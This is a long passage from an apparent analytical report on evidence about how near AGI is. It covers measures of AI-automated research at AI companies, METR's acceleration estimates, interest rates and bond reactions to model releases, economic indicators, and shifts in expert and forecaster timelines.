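A loop above the threshold might not lead to AGI either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at making training code run faster, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at an accountant's job. The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced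 the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training would be only twice as efficient, and then the gains would stop.

### Code and progress

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic says AI writes over 80% of its code, and Google says AI writes 50% of its new code. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures show that the companies rely heavily on AI, but large increases in the amount of code can produce quite small gains in progress.

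One reason is Amdahl's law, which Newman used in his slow scenario. Suppose a researcher spent 40% of her week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times faster. Everything else takes as long as before, so she finishes a week's work in 65% of the time and is about 1.5 times as productive. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code.

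Research also needs chips. In 2024, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went on experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them all 1.5 times as productive raises total output by only about 15%. These proportions are partly invented, but they show how eight times as much code could speed up research only modestly.

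AI may also have done the easiest work first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot picking apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will fill baskets quickly on the first day and then stop. Someone who extrapolated from the first day would greatly overestimate the harvest.

METR tried to measure AI's contribution to AI research using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each additional 1% speed-up had taken people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost around $2,500. It then gave six AI models the already optimised code and let them spend up to $10,000, which would buy a speed-up of about 4% at the human rate. The models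 made only small contributions.

That seems to conflict with METR's pilot on a fixed training script, in which people worked much faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6. But people were directing both models. A fixed task is good for comparing models because its difficulty doesn't change, but it can't show whether AI will find the improvements that are left after years of work by experts.

### The work that Claude leads

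Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tries to cover the whole job. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which had divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI had automated each. The shares below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | Who does the work | Share at Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | AI, from end to end | None |
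| 4, "leads" | AI does most of it from a high-level request, and a person supervises | 26% |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction | At least 64% |
| 0 to 2 | People do it, with some help from AI or none | Under 10% |

In February, the share at level 4 had been under 1%. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured this. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then gave the rating.

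The index is a much better measure than lines of code because it includes work such as planning experiments. But the jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was. A task counts only once it reaches level 4, so many tasks could have improved steadily through level 3 and then reached level 4 within a few months of one another. For the same reason, the figure could rise very quickly from here, since most of the remaining work is at level 3.

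Claude is also rating Claude, and any bias in its own favour would raise the score. Even with a perfect rater, the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads" would be a matter of opinion, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Epoch AI warns that future AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of today's human research tasks would then miss the most important work, and would still include tasks that AIs doing research may not need, such as writing memos for one another.

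In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The title suggests more ability than the company's own estimates support. By those estimates, its agents were still failing in October at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A system with that record might still be useful if it cost very little and ran overnight, so the claim isn't absurd, but it is stronger evidence of usefulness than of the ability to work independently.

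Spending is harder to dismiss. A chart that Willison reproduced from an OpenAI report shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Companies are short of chips and wouldn't use so many on agents unless they expected a benefit. They could still be wrong about the benefit, as the programmers in METR's trial were.

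These measures give little evidence about whether AI can choose what to work on. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In an outside test for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that other people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected the agents' papers. Two case studies aren't conclusive, but they fit the pattern in METR's new test suite, where models did worst when the work called for judgement.

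### A doubling of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold based on results rather than tasks, which is met if AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In September 2026 the company said it had not reached this threshold. Two months later, in a report on Anthropic, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appears to have already been crossed.

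Whether she is right depends on what "attributable" means. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate, which is short of a doubling. If a doubling mostly due to AI is enough, Anthropic has probably met the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is consistent with either answer, and one year is a short time for judging whether a change is sustained.

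Measuring the pace of progress has a great advantage over the other measures, because the amount of code AI writes matters only if better models arrive sooner. But the pace can also rise because a company bought more chips or hired more people. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He suspected that one impressive benchmark result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating.

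By November there was more evidence, but much of it was private. According to thezvi, including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times and refutes the argument that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had not otherwise changed. Someone looking only at the company's public models could still make that argument.

If METR is right, this is among the strongest evidence so far for shorter timelines. In Newman's slow scenario, AI only doubled the speed of the researchers looking for breakthroughs, and overall progress would have sped up by less. A whole company already advancing at twice its old pace in 2026 is more likely in his fast scenario. But that scenario also had AI producing most of the innovations, which has not happened. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training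 on its own.

METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This matters more for AGI than the doubling does, because a doubling that levels off brings AGI forward by only a limited amount. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how good it is.

### What outsiders can see

Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of these measures, defined them, collected the data and decided when to publish. They have reasons to skew the results in either direction. A company that is preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic is, benefits if investors think its models are improving themselves. But a company may face expensive precautions or new regulation if it admits to crossing a safety threshold.

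METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

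Outsiders may also learn of this sign late. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. A company could automate most of its research months before releasing the model that did it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out, and that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. If so, silence from the companies is weak evidence that no such acceleration is under way.

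Outside evaluators can fix part of this. Anthropic plans to embed people from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. They could check whether tasks rated as "led" by Claude really were, and they would learn of a sudden acceleration when it began. The public would still have to trust their judgement. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep a method secret, but it applies much less to a number such as the share of spending that goes on chips.

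Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 standard metrics. Several would be cheap to report and harder to colour than a survey:

- the number and seniority of human researchers, which might fall as AI takes over their work
- the share of research spending that goes on computing rather than people
- how researchers divide their time, for instance between writing code and checking AI's output
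- the list of actions that AI may take without a person's approval

Each metric could also change for other reasons. Spending on computing could rise because a company is training larger models, and headcount could fall because it is short of money. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They suggest that companies report the more sensitive ones confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. The public would then learn whether research was becoming automated, but not which company was ahead or how it had got there.

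Even with common metrics, it would be unclear how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value of its published automation metrics it would limit automated research. It adds that none of Anthropic's metrics measures whether staff still understand the research. A company could report every number accurately while its researchers no longer understood why their models were improving, which would make them poor judges of how long the improvement would last.

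The most useful disclosures for forecasting would show whether the feedback condition holds. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a shortage of chips would soon limit what even a vast supply of AI researchers could do.

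## Economic data and financial markets

Outsiders can check little of what AI companies report about their own research, but anyone can look up interest rates, employment and firms' spending. These figures are harder to fake than survey answers because they record what people do with their money. It is still hard to know when approaching AGI should start to affect them, and what caused any particular change.

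Employment and productivity are lagging signs of AGI. They change only after firms have bought AI, learned to use it and reorganised their work, and statistical agencies publish the data later still. Asset prices could be leading signs, because investors trade on what they expect. If most investors became convinced that AGI would arrive in 2030, prices should move almost immediately, before any firm had bought it.

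### Why AGI should raise interest rates

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to measure how soon investors expect transformative AI. That November, they developed the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

People mostly save so that they can spend later. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer more interest. So an AI that made everyone rich and an AI that killed everyone should both raise *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In its simplest form, the relationship is

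r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and g is the consumption growth people expect. ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they may not live to see it. γ measures how strongly they want to keep consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% raises r from 3% to 11%. If expected growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise to about 6% and r to about 8%.

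Investors can't be certain about AI, so Chow and colleagues also put probabilities into a fuller version of the model. They assumed that transformative AI, if it came, would have an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of causing extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI, as seen in early 2023 | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
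| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Chow and colleagues concluded from this that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of less than ten years. Their model predicts rates that are too high overall, since it gave 2.8% even with no chance of transformative AI. They therefore put more weight on the increases in the table, and an increase of 6.5 points would have been obvious.

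Some evidence supports the theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates have tended to come before high growth. The evidence about death comes from individuals in Malawi, who saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives there. But the world economy has never grown by 30% a year, and nobody has observed a bond market in which investors expected extinction, so the argument relies on theory for these cases, which matter most.

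### Whether investors can bet on AGI

A low interest rate is evidence about when AGI will arrive only if investors have good information and act on it. Chow and colleagues think investors have a strong incentive to do so. By their estimate, a rise of three percentage points in real rates would cut the value of one fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%, so an investor who was sure AGI was near could make a very large profit by betting against the fund. Paul Christiano, who made the Olympiad forecast, wrote that he was betting against 30-year government bonds.

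However, a trader's forecast has to come true soon. If rates fall for two years before they rise, lenders may force her to close the bet at a loss, and a fund manager's clients may leave long before 2040. A bet on extinction is even less attractive, because the winner may have no time to spend the money. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion piece by the same economists, pointed out that no client pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

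Chow and colleagues reply that people who expect extinction can benefit without waiting for the market to agree, by borrowing now and spending the money. That is true, but the amount AI researchers can borrow is tiny compared with the roughly $17 trillion of US government debt that private investors held, so the people who know most about AI can't move interest rates much alone. A low rate is therefore good evidence that large investors do not expect AGI soon, but weaker evidence that it isn't coming soon.

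Share prices are even harder to interpret. Investors may buy an AI company's shares because they expect it to sell a lot of useful software, which it could do without building AGI. Expecting AGI could also lower share prices, because investors fear extinction or because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

### Where long-term rates stand

*US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives the 30-year real rate as 3.19% on 23 November 2026, about twice its level at the end of 2022. In the model, a rise of 1.6 points falls between the rows for a 20% and a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. The rise is consistent with investors starting to believe in transformative AI, but does not show that they have.

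Expectations of AGI may have raised real interest rates, but rates have been this high before for other reasons. TIPSWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that the US government paid 3.465% on similar bonds in October 2001, when hardly any investor was thinking about AGI. It attributes this year's rise mostly to an inflation shock. These bonds already compensate investors for inflation, so the shock must work indirectly, mainly by leading them to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. In late November, market prices implied about a 95% chance of another rise in December.

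Central bank policy should affect interest rates mostly over the next few years, whereas AGI could affect them for decades. The 10-year real rate was 2.78%. Together with the 30-year rate, this implies that investors wanted roughly 3.4% a year after inflation to lend from 2036 to 2056. High rates therefore extend beyond the period when the Federal Reserve is fighting inflation. But part of the 3.4% is extra interest that investors demand for tying up their money for so long, and nobody can observe how large that part is.

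Anyone who followed the economists' advice in 2023 and bet on higher interest rates has probably profited so far, but the profit doesn't prove them right about AI. The rise in rates is only a little more likely if investors have begun to expect AGI than if they haven't, so it should hardly change estimates of when AGI will arrive.

### What bonds do when a new model comes out

One way to separate the effects of AI from those of inflation and central banks is to study how bonds move around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. It measures how US government bond yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and also over a shorter window of 15 days on each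 side. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price, so it falls when the price rises.

Yields fell, although the simple theory predicts that impressive models should push them up. The average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and it began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they adjusted for testing many kinds of bond, random dates produced a result this extreme about 4% of the time in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one.

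They also divided the releases by what happened to the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system. The forecast date moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group, which makes coincidence less likely. The fall remained when they removed any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

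There are still reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall. The releases had no consistent effect on the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI. News about AI that moved government bonds would probably move Nvidia's share price too, unless shareholders had already expected the news or its good and bad effects for them cancelled out. Thirty falls of a tenth of a percentage point would also add up to three points, yet the 10-year real rate was slightly higher in late 2025 than at the end of 2022. Either something else pushed rates back up, or the effects wore off after the six weeks the study covers.

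If AI did cause the fall, economists disagree about why.

| Explanation | Why yields would fall |
|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | They have more reason to save |
| Investors think extinction or unlimited abundance is less likely | They are more likely to need their savings |
| AI's gains go mostly to people who own shares | Other people expect to be poorer, and the rich save much of what they gain |
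| Faster growth will make the government's debts easier to repay | Its bonds become safer, so buyers accept a lower return |

In the simple model, the average release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, which would be most of America's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and look for other explanations.

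In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, share owners gain and everyone else loses. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), annual growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The formula above would give an interest rate of 12%. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that rates would rise substantially if people expected their share of AI's output to depend on how wealthy they are when AI arrives.

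Kung, Lustig and Paron propose the explanation about government debt in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If they are right, insurance against an American default should get cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Perhaps investors care who will collect the profits.

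The study gives some reason to think that bond investors pay attention to AI. It also weakens the case for using interest rates to predict when AGI will arrive, because a forecaster who doesn't know whether good news about AI should raise or lower rates can't learn much when they move.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in the economy that computers and AI were about to push growth above 20% a year. In his model, this happens if machines can replace workers easily enough. As machines get cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their money on them. Eventually machines do nearly all the work, including making more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

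The model implies that certain statistics should change well before growth takes off, and Nordhaus checked six of them in American data. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes a monthly tracker, based partly on his list, that Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now runs.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | The Stanford tracker in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Unclear | Leaves it out as too hard to measure |
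| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No | Leaves it out because it could go either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss a lot of productivity growth | No | Leaves it out as too hard to measure |

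Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, economic growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At the rate capital's share had been rising, it would reach that level around 2100.

This is decent evidence that the process in his model was not far advanced, but it is little help in judging how near AGI is. The extrapolation to 2100 assumes that machines keep replacing workers at the old rate. Because AGI would be a new kind of machine, data from the decades before its invention couldn't show how quickly it would replace people. A laboratory could be a year from building AGI while capital's share of income rose by its usual half a point.

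The Stanford tracker has 12 indicators. In July, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall. A "strong" rating can reflect an older trend, because the tracker compares each figure with what would have been likely if the trend had stopped in 2010. Capital's share of income, for example, gets this rating for continuing a rise that began long before ChatGPT. The real interest rate is rated as only mild evidence, and that rating is based on the assumption that AGI would push the rate up.

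### Revenue, adoption and young workers

AI companies' revenue rises before productivity does, because customers pay for AI before they reorganise their work around it. Anthropic said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion that August, and it has kept growing quickly. The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts. The reasoning behind such an anchor is that AI able to do most work should bring in a sizeable part of what people now earn for doing it.

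A forecast based on AI revenue depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Suppose AI companies together earn $100 billion a year, and AGI will be close once they earn $5 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's wages. They would reach that level in about three and a half years if revenue tripled every year, between five and six years if it doubled, and nearly ten years if it grew by 50%. New industries usually slow down as they grow, so a forecaster also has to guess when the slowdown will start.

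Revenue can overstate or understate progress toward AGI. A company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a very good coding assistant that is useless for most other jobs. If the price of a task fell by 90% while customers bought ten times as many, revenue would stay the same even though AI was doing ten times as much work. A company might also keep its best model for its own research, in which case that model would bring in no revenue.

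The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from about 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% two years later. The Bureau then broadened the question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function. This raised the figure sharply, so the old and new numbers aren't directly comparable. Most firms still said no to the broader question in 2026.

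This survey is useful for studying how AI spreads, but it provides little evidence about how near AGI is. It counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter the same as a law firm that has AI do half its research. The share of firms using AI would probably have kept rising even if models had stopped improving in 2025, because many firms had not yet tried the existing ones.

Employment of young workers might be a better sign, because junior jobs often consist of the well-defined tasks that AI handles best. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and two colleagues published a study of payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly, and the gap has widened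 since.

AI is a plausible cause, but technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm. Even if AI explains the whole gap, an assistant that does a junior programmer's tasks under supervision would be enough to produce it, and such an assistant could exist decades before AGI. If AI were close to doing entire jobs, we should expect the losses to spread to experienced workers. The age at which the effect stops may therefore be better evidence of how near AGI is than the size of the effect among the youngest workers.

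### AGI without a boom, and a boom without AGI

If firms adopt AI slowly, AGI could arrive before economic statistics show a clear effect. Suppose AI users account for a fifth of the economy, and AI makes them 20% more productive at a quarter of their work. Total output then rises by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in productivity growth. If a company built AGI tomorrow, the figure would stay the same until firms found uses for it, trained their staff and resolved legal concerns.

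Productivity can even fall at first, because firms spend time and money reorganising before they see any benefit. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. Brynjolfsson thinks America has reached the rising part. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025.

Others doubt that AI has caused a productivity boom. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that productivity grew about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the recent figures to 2009, when productivity rose mainly because firms cut hours faster than output. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output accelerated. Brynjolfsson's own lab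 found in July 2026 that productivity growth showed no break from recent levels. The sceptics have the stronger case so far, but it concerns how much AI has changed the economy, so a forecaster shouldn't lengthen her AGI timeline much because of it.

Growth could also surge while AGI is still far away, because building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI they run works well. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025.

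Such spending shows what the companies expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were likely to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, and calculate that the investment makes sense if AI makes its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. That would be an enormous boom, but it could happen without AGI. The companies could also be wrong, in which case they would stop building and growth would fall, even if researchers were still making progress towards AGI.

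## How forecasters and institutions have responded to events

Heavy investment shows that some companies expect AI to become far more valuable, but not when they expect AGI. On timing, the longest record of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016.

### How wording moved the expert surveys

For the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at "every task" within 45 years and in "every occupation" within 122 years (Yudkowsky's essay gives 44 and 121).

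The people who got the occupation question had just estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then when a job they expected to last especially long would be. On average, respondents educated in Europe expected AI researchers to be automated in about 80 years, compared with 109 for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America. Researchers who had just predicted that their own job would last a century would find it hard to say that machines will be able to do every job in 45 years.

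The order of the questions could therefore explain much of the gap. It doesn't explain why AI research seemed so hard to automate, when the people who got the task wording implied that machines would do it within 45 years. Perhaps automation seems more distant when people picture a particular job, especially one they know well. Respondents educated in Asia were also somewhat inconsistent, since they expected every job to be automatable in 104 years but AI research alone to take 109.

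Grace and colleagues found a similar gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations in their 2023 survey, and do not know its cause. They note that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people may imagine physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". They also asked people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common kind of answer was computing and mathematics. Three years later, AI has taken over more of programming than of most other kinds of work.

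Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within certain numbers of years. Both methods should produce the same forecast, but the 50% date was 17 years away when people named years and 34 when they gave chances. AI Impacts averages the two because it doesn't know which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves also require judgement.

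The individual dates from these surveys are not very reliable, but changes from one survey to the next are more informative because AI Impacts has kept its main questions nearly the same.

| Answers collected | 50% chance that AI can do every task | 50% chance that AI can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

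The task date hardly moved for six years, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also gave 2060. The occupation date moved 26 years later over the same period, probably because of noise. The task date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The researchers' dates for 32 specific milestones moved only one year earlier on average in 2023, and 11 of them moved later. So the researchers can't have derived their new date for "every task" from the milestones. ChatGPT may have changed their impression of how close machines were to matching people, or public discussion of AI may have made an early date seem more respectable.

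The latest survey is too old to show how researchers reacted to the events of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but had collected the answers 21 months earlier, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10% of the people invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

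Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a much smaller, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

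Yet 52% of the same researchers said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must believe both this and that AGI exists already or will within five years, because the shares holding each view add up to more than 100%. Someone who expects the breakthrough soon can consistently believe both, but someone who thinks AGI is already here without one cannot. Even if the sample was representative, it was so small that the true share who think AGI exists could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%.

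### Forecasts since 2025

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first weakly general AI moved ten months later, to August 2028. The median for the first general AI system moved three months later, to October 2032.

A median can slip simply because time passes, even if forecasters have seen no evidence against AGI. Seventeen months had passed, so people who thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each month should have moved their median 17 months later, while people with a firm date in mind shouldn't have moved it at all. A slip of three or ten months falls between these two cases, so it is consistent with no overall change in how forecasters saw the evidence.

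But METR's time horizons had grown from about one hour to twelve, so the lack of change is surprising. Forecasters may have already expected that growth, or thought it had little to do with the questions. For example, the question about a general AI system requires a machine to assemble a complicated model car, among other things, and robots have improved more slowly than software. We can't tell which explanation is right, because the median combines nearly two thousand people's forecasts without their reasons.

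The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 for AGI can't show a trend, because the panel first answered that question in a survey in April and May 2026. The only question it had answered before was about AI's impact on society by 2040. That question used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

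Over nine months, the average expert's expected level rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, as did the average superforecaster's, from 7.50 to 7.89. Among everyone who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than one and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute's summary doesn't give the panellists' reasons.

The experts' answers on impact also seem inconsistent with their answers on AGI. On average they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach level 9 or 10, roughly what "transformative AI" means. Yet their forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI, by the institute's demanding definition, by the end of 2039. Some of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median. The rest makes sense only if experts think AI could transform the world before it meets that definition.

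According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. In an April update, they and a colleague estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

Their forecasts became slightly shorter again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. The project's model forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, rather than AGI itself. This is an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model relied on METR's time horizons, and the forecasters have now added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up work. They say they feel somewhat more confident, although their dates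 hardly moved.

### Did forecasters react too little?

People who underreact to evidence tend to keep revising in the same direction, because each revision is too small. AI Impacts' survey date for AI doing "every task" has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, though only by a year at first. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their forecasts in both directions, as we should expect from people who respond to mixed news. But a run of three revisions is weak evidence about whether forecasters underreact, and forecasts that have already come true or failed are a better test.

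In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks 38 of their forecasts that had settled by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

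The gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad surprised them even more. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was well above both groups'. Because the experts had thought the medal 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, anyone who had trusted both groups equally should have trusted the experts' judgement of AI somewhat more afterwards.

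The institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake. In April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every 215 days, slower than even METR's long-run trend. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

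The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. If METR's long-run trend continued from the May reading, the horizon would reach eight hours in about nine months. The readings are noisy, and growth could slow, but an expert who expects a delay of several years should be able to explain what will cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

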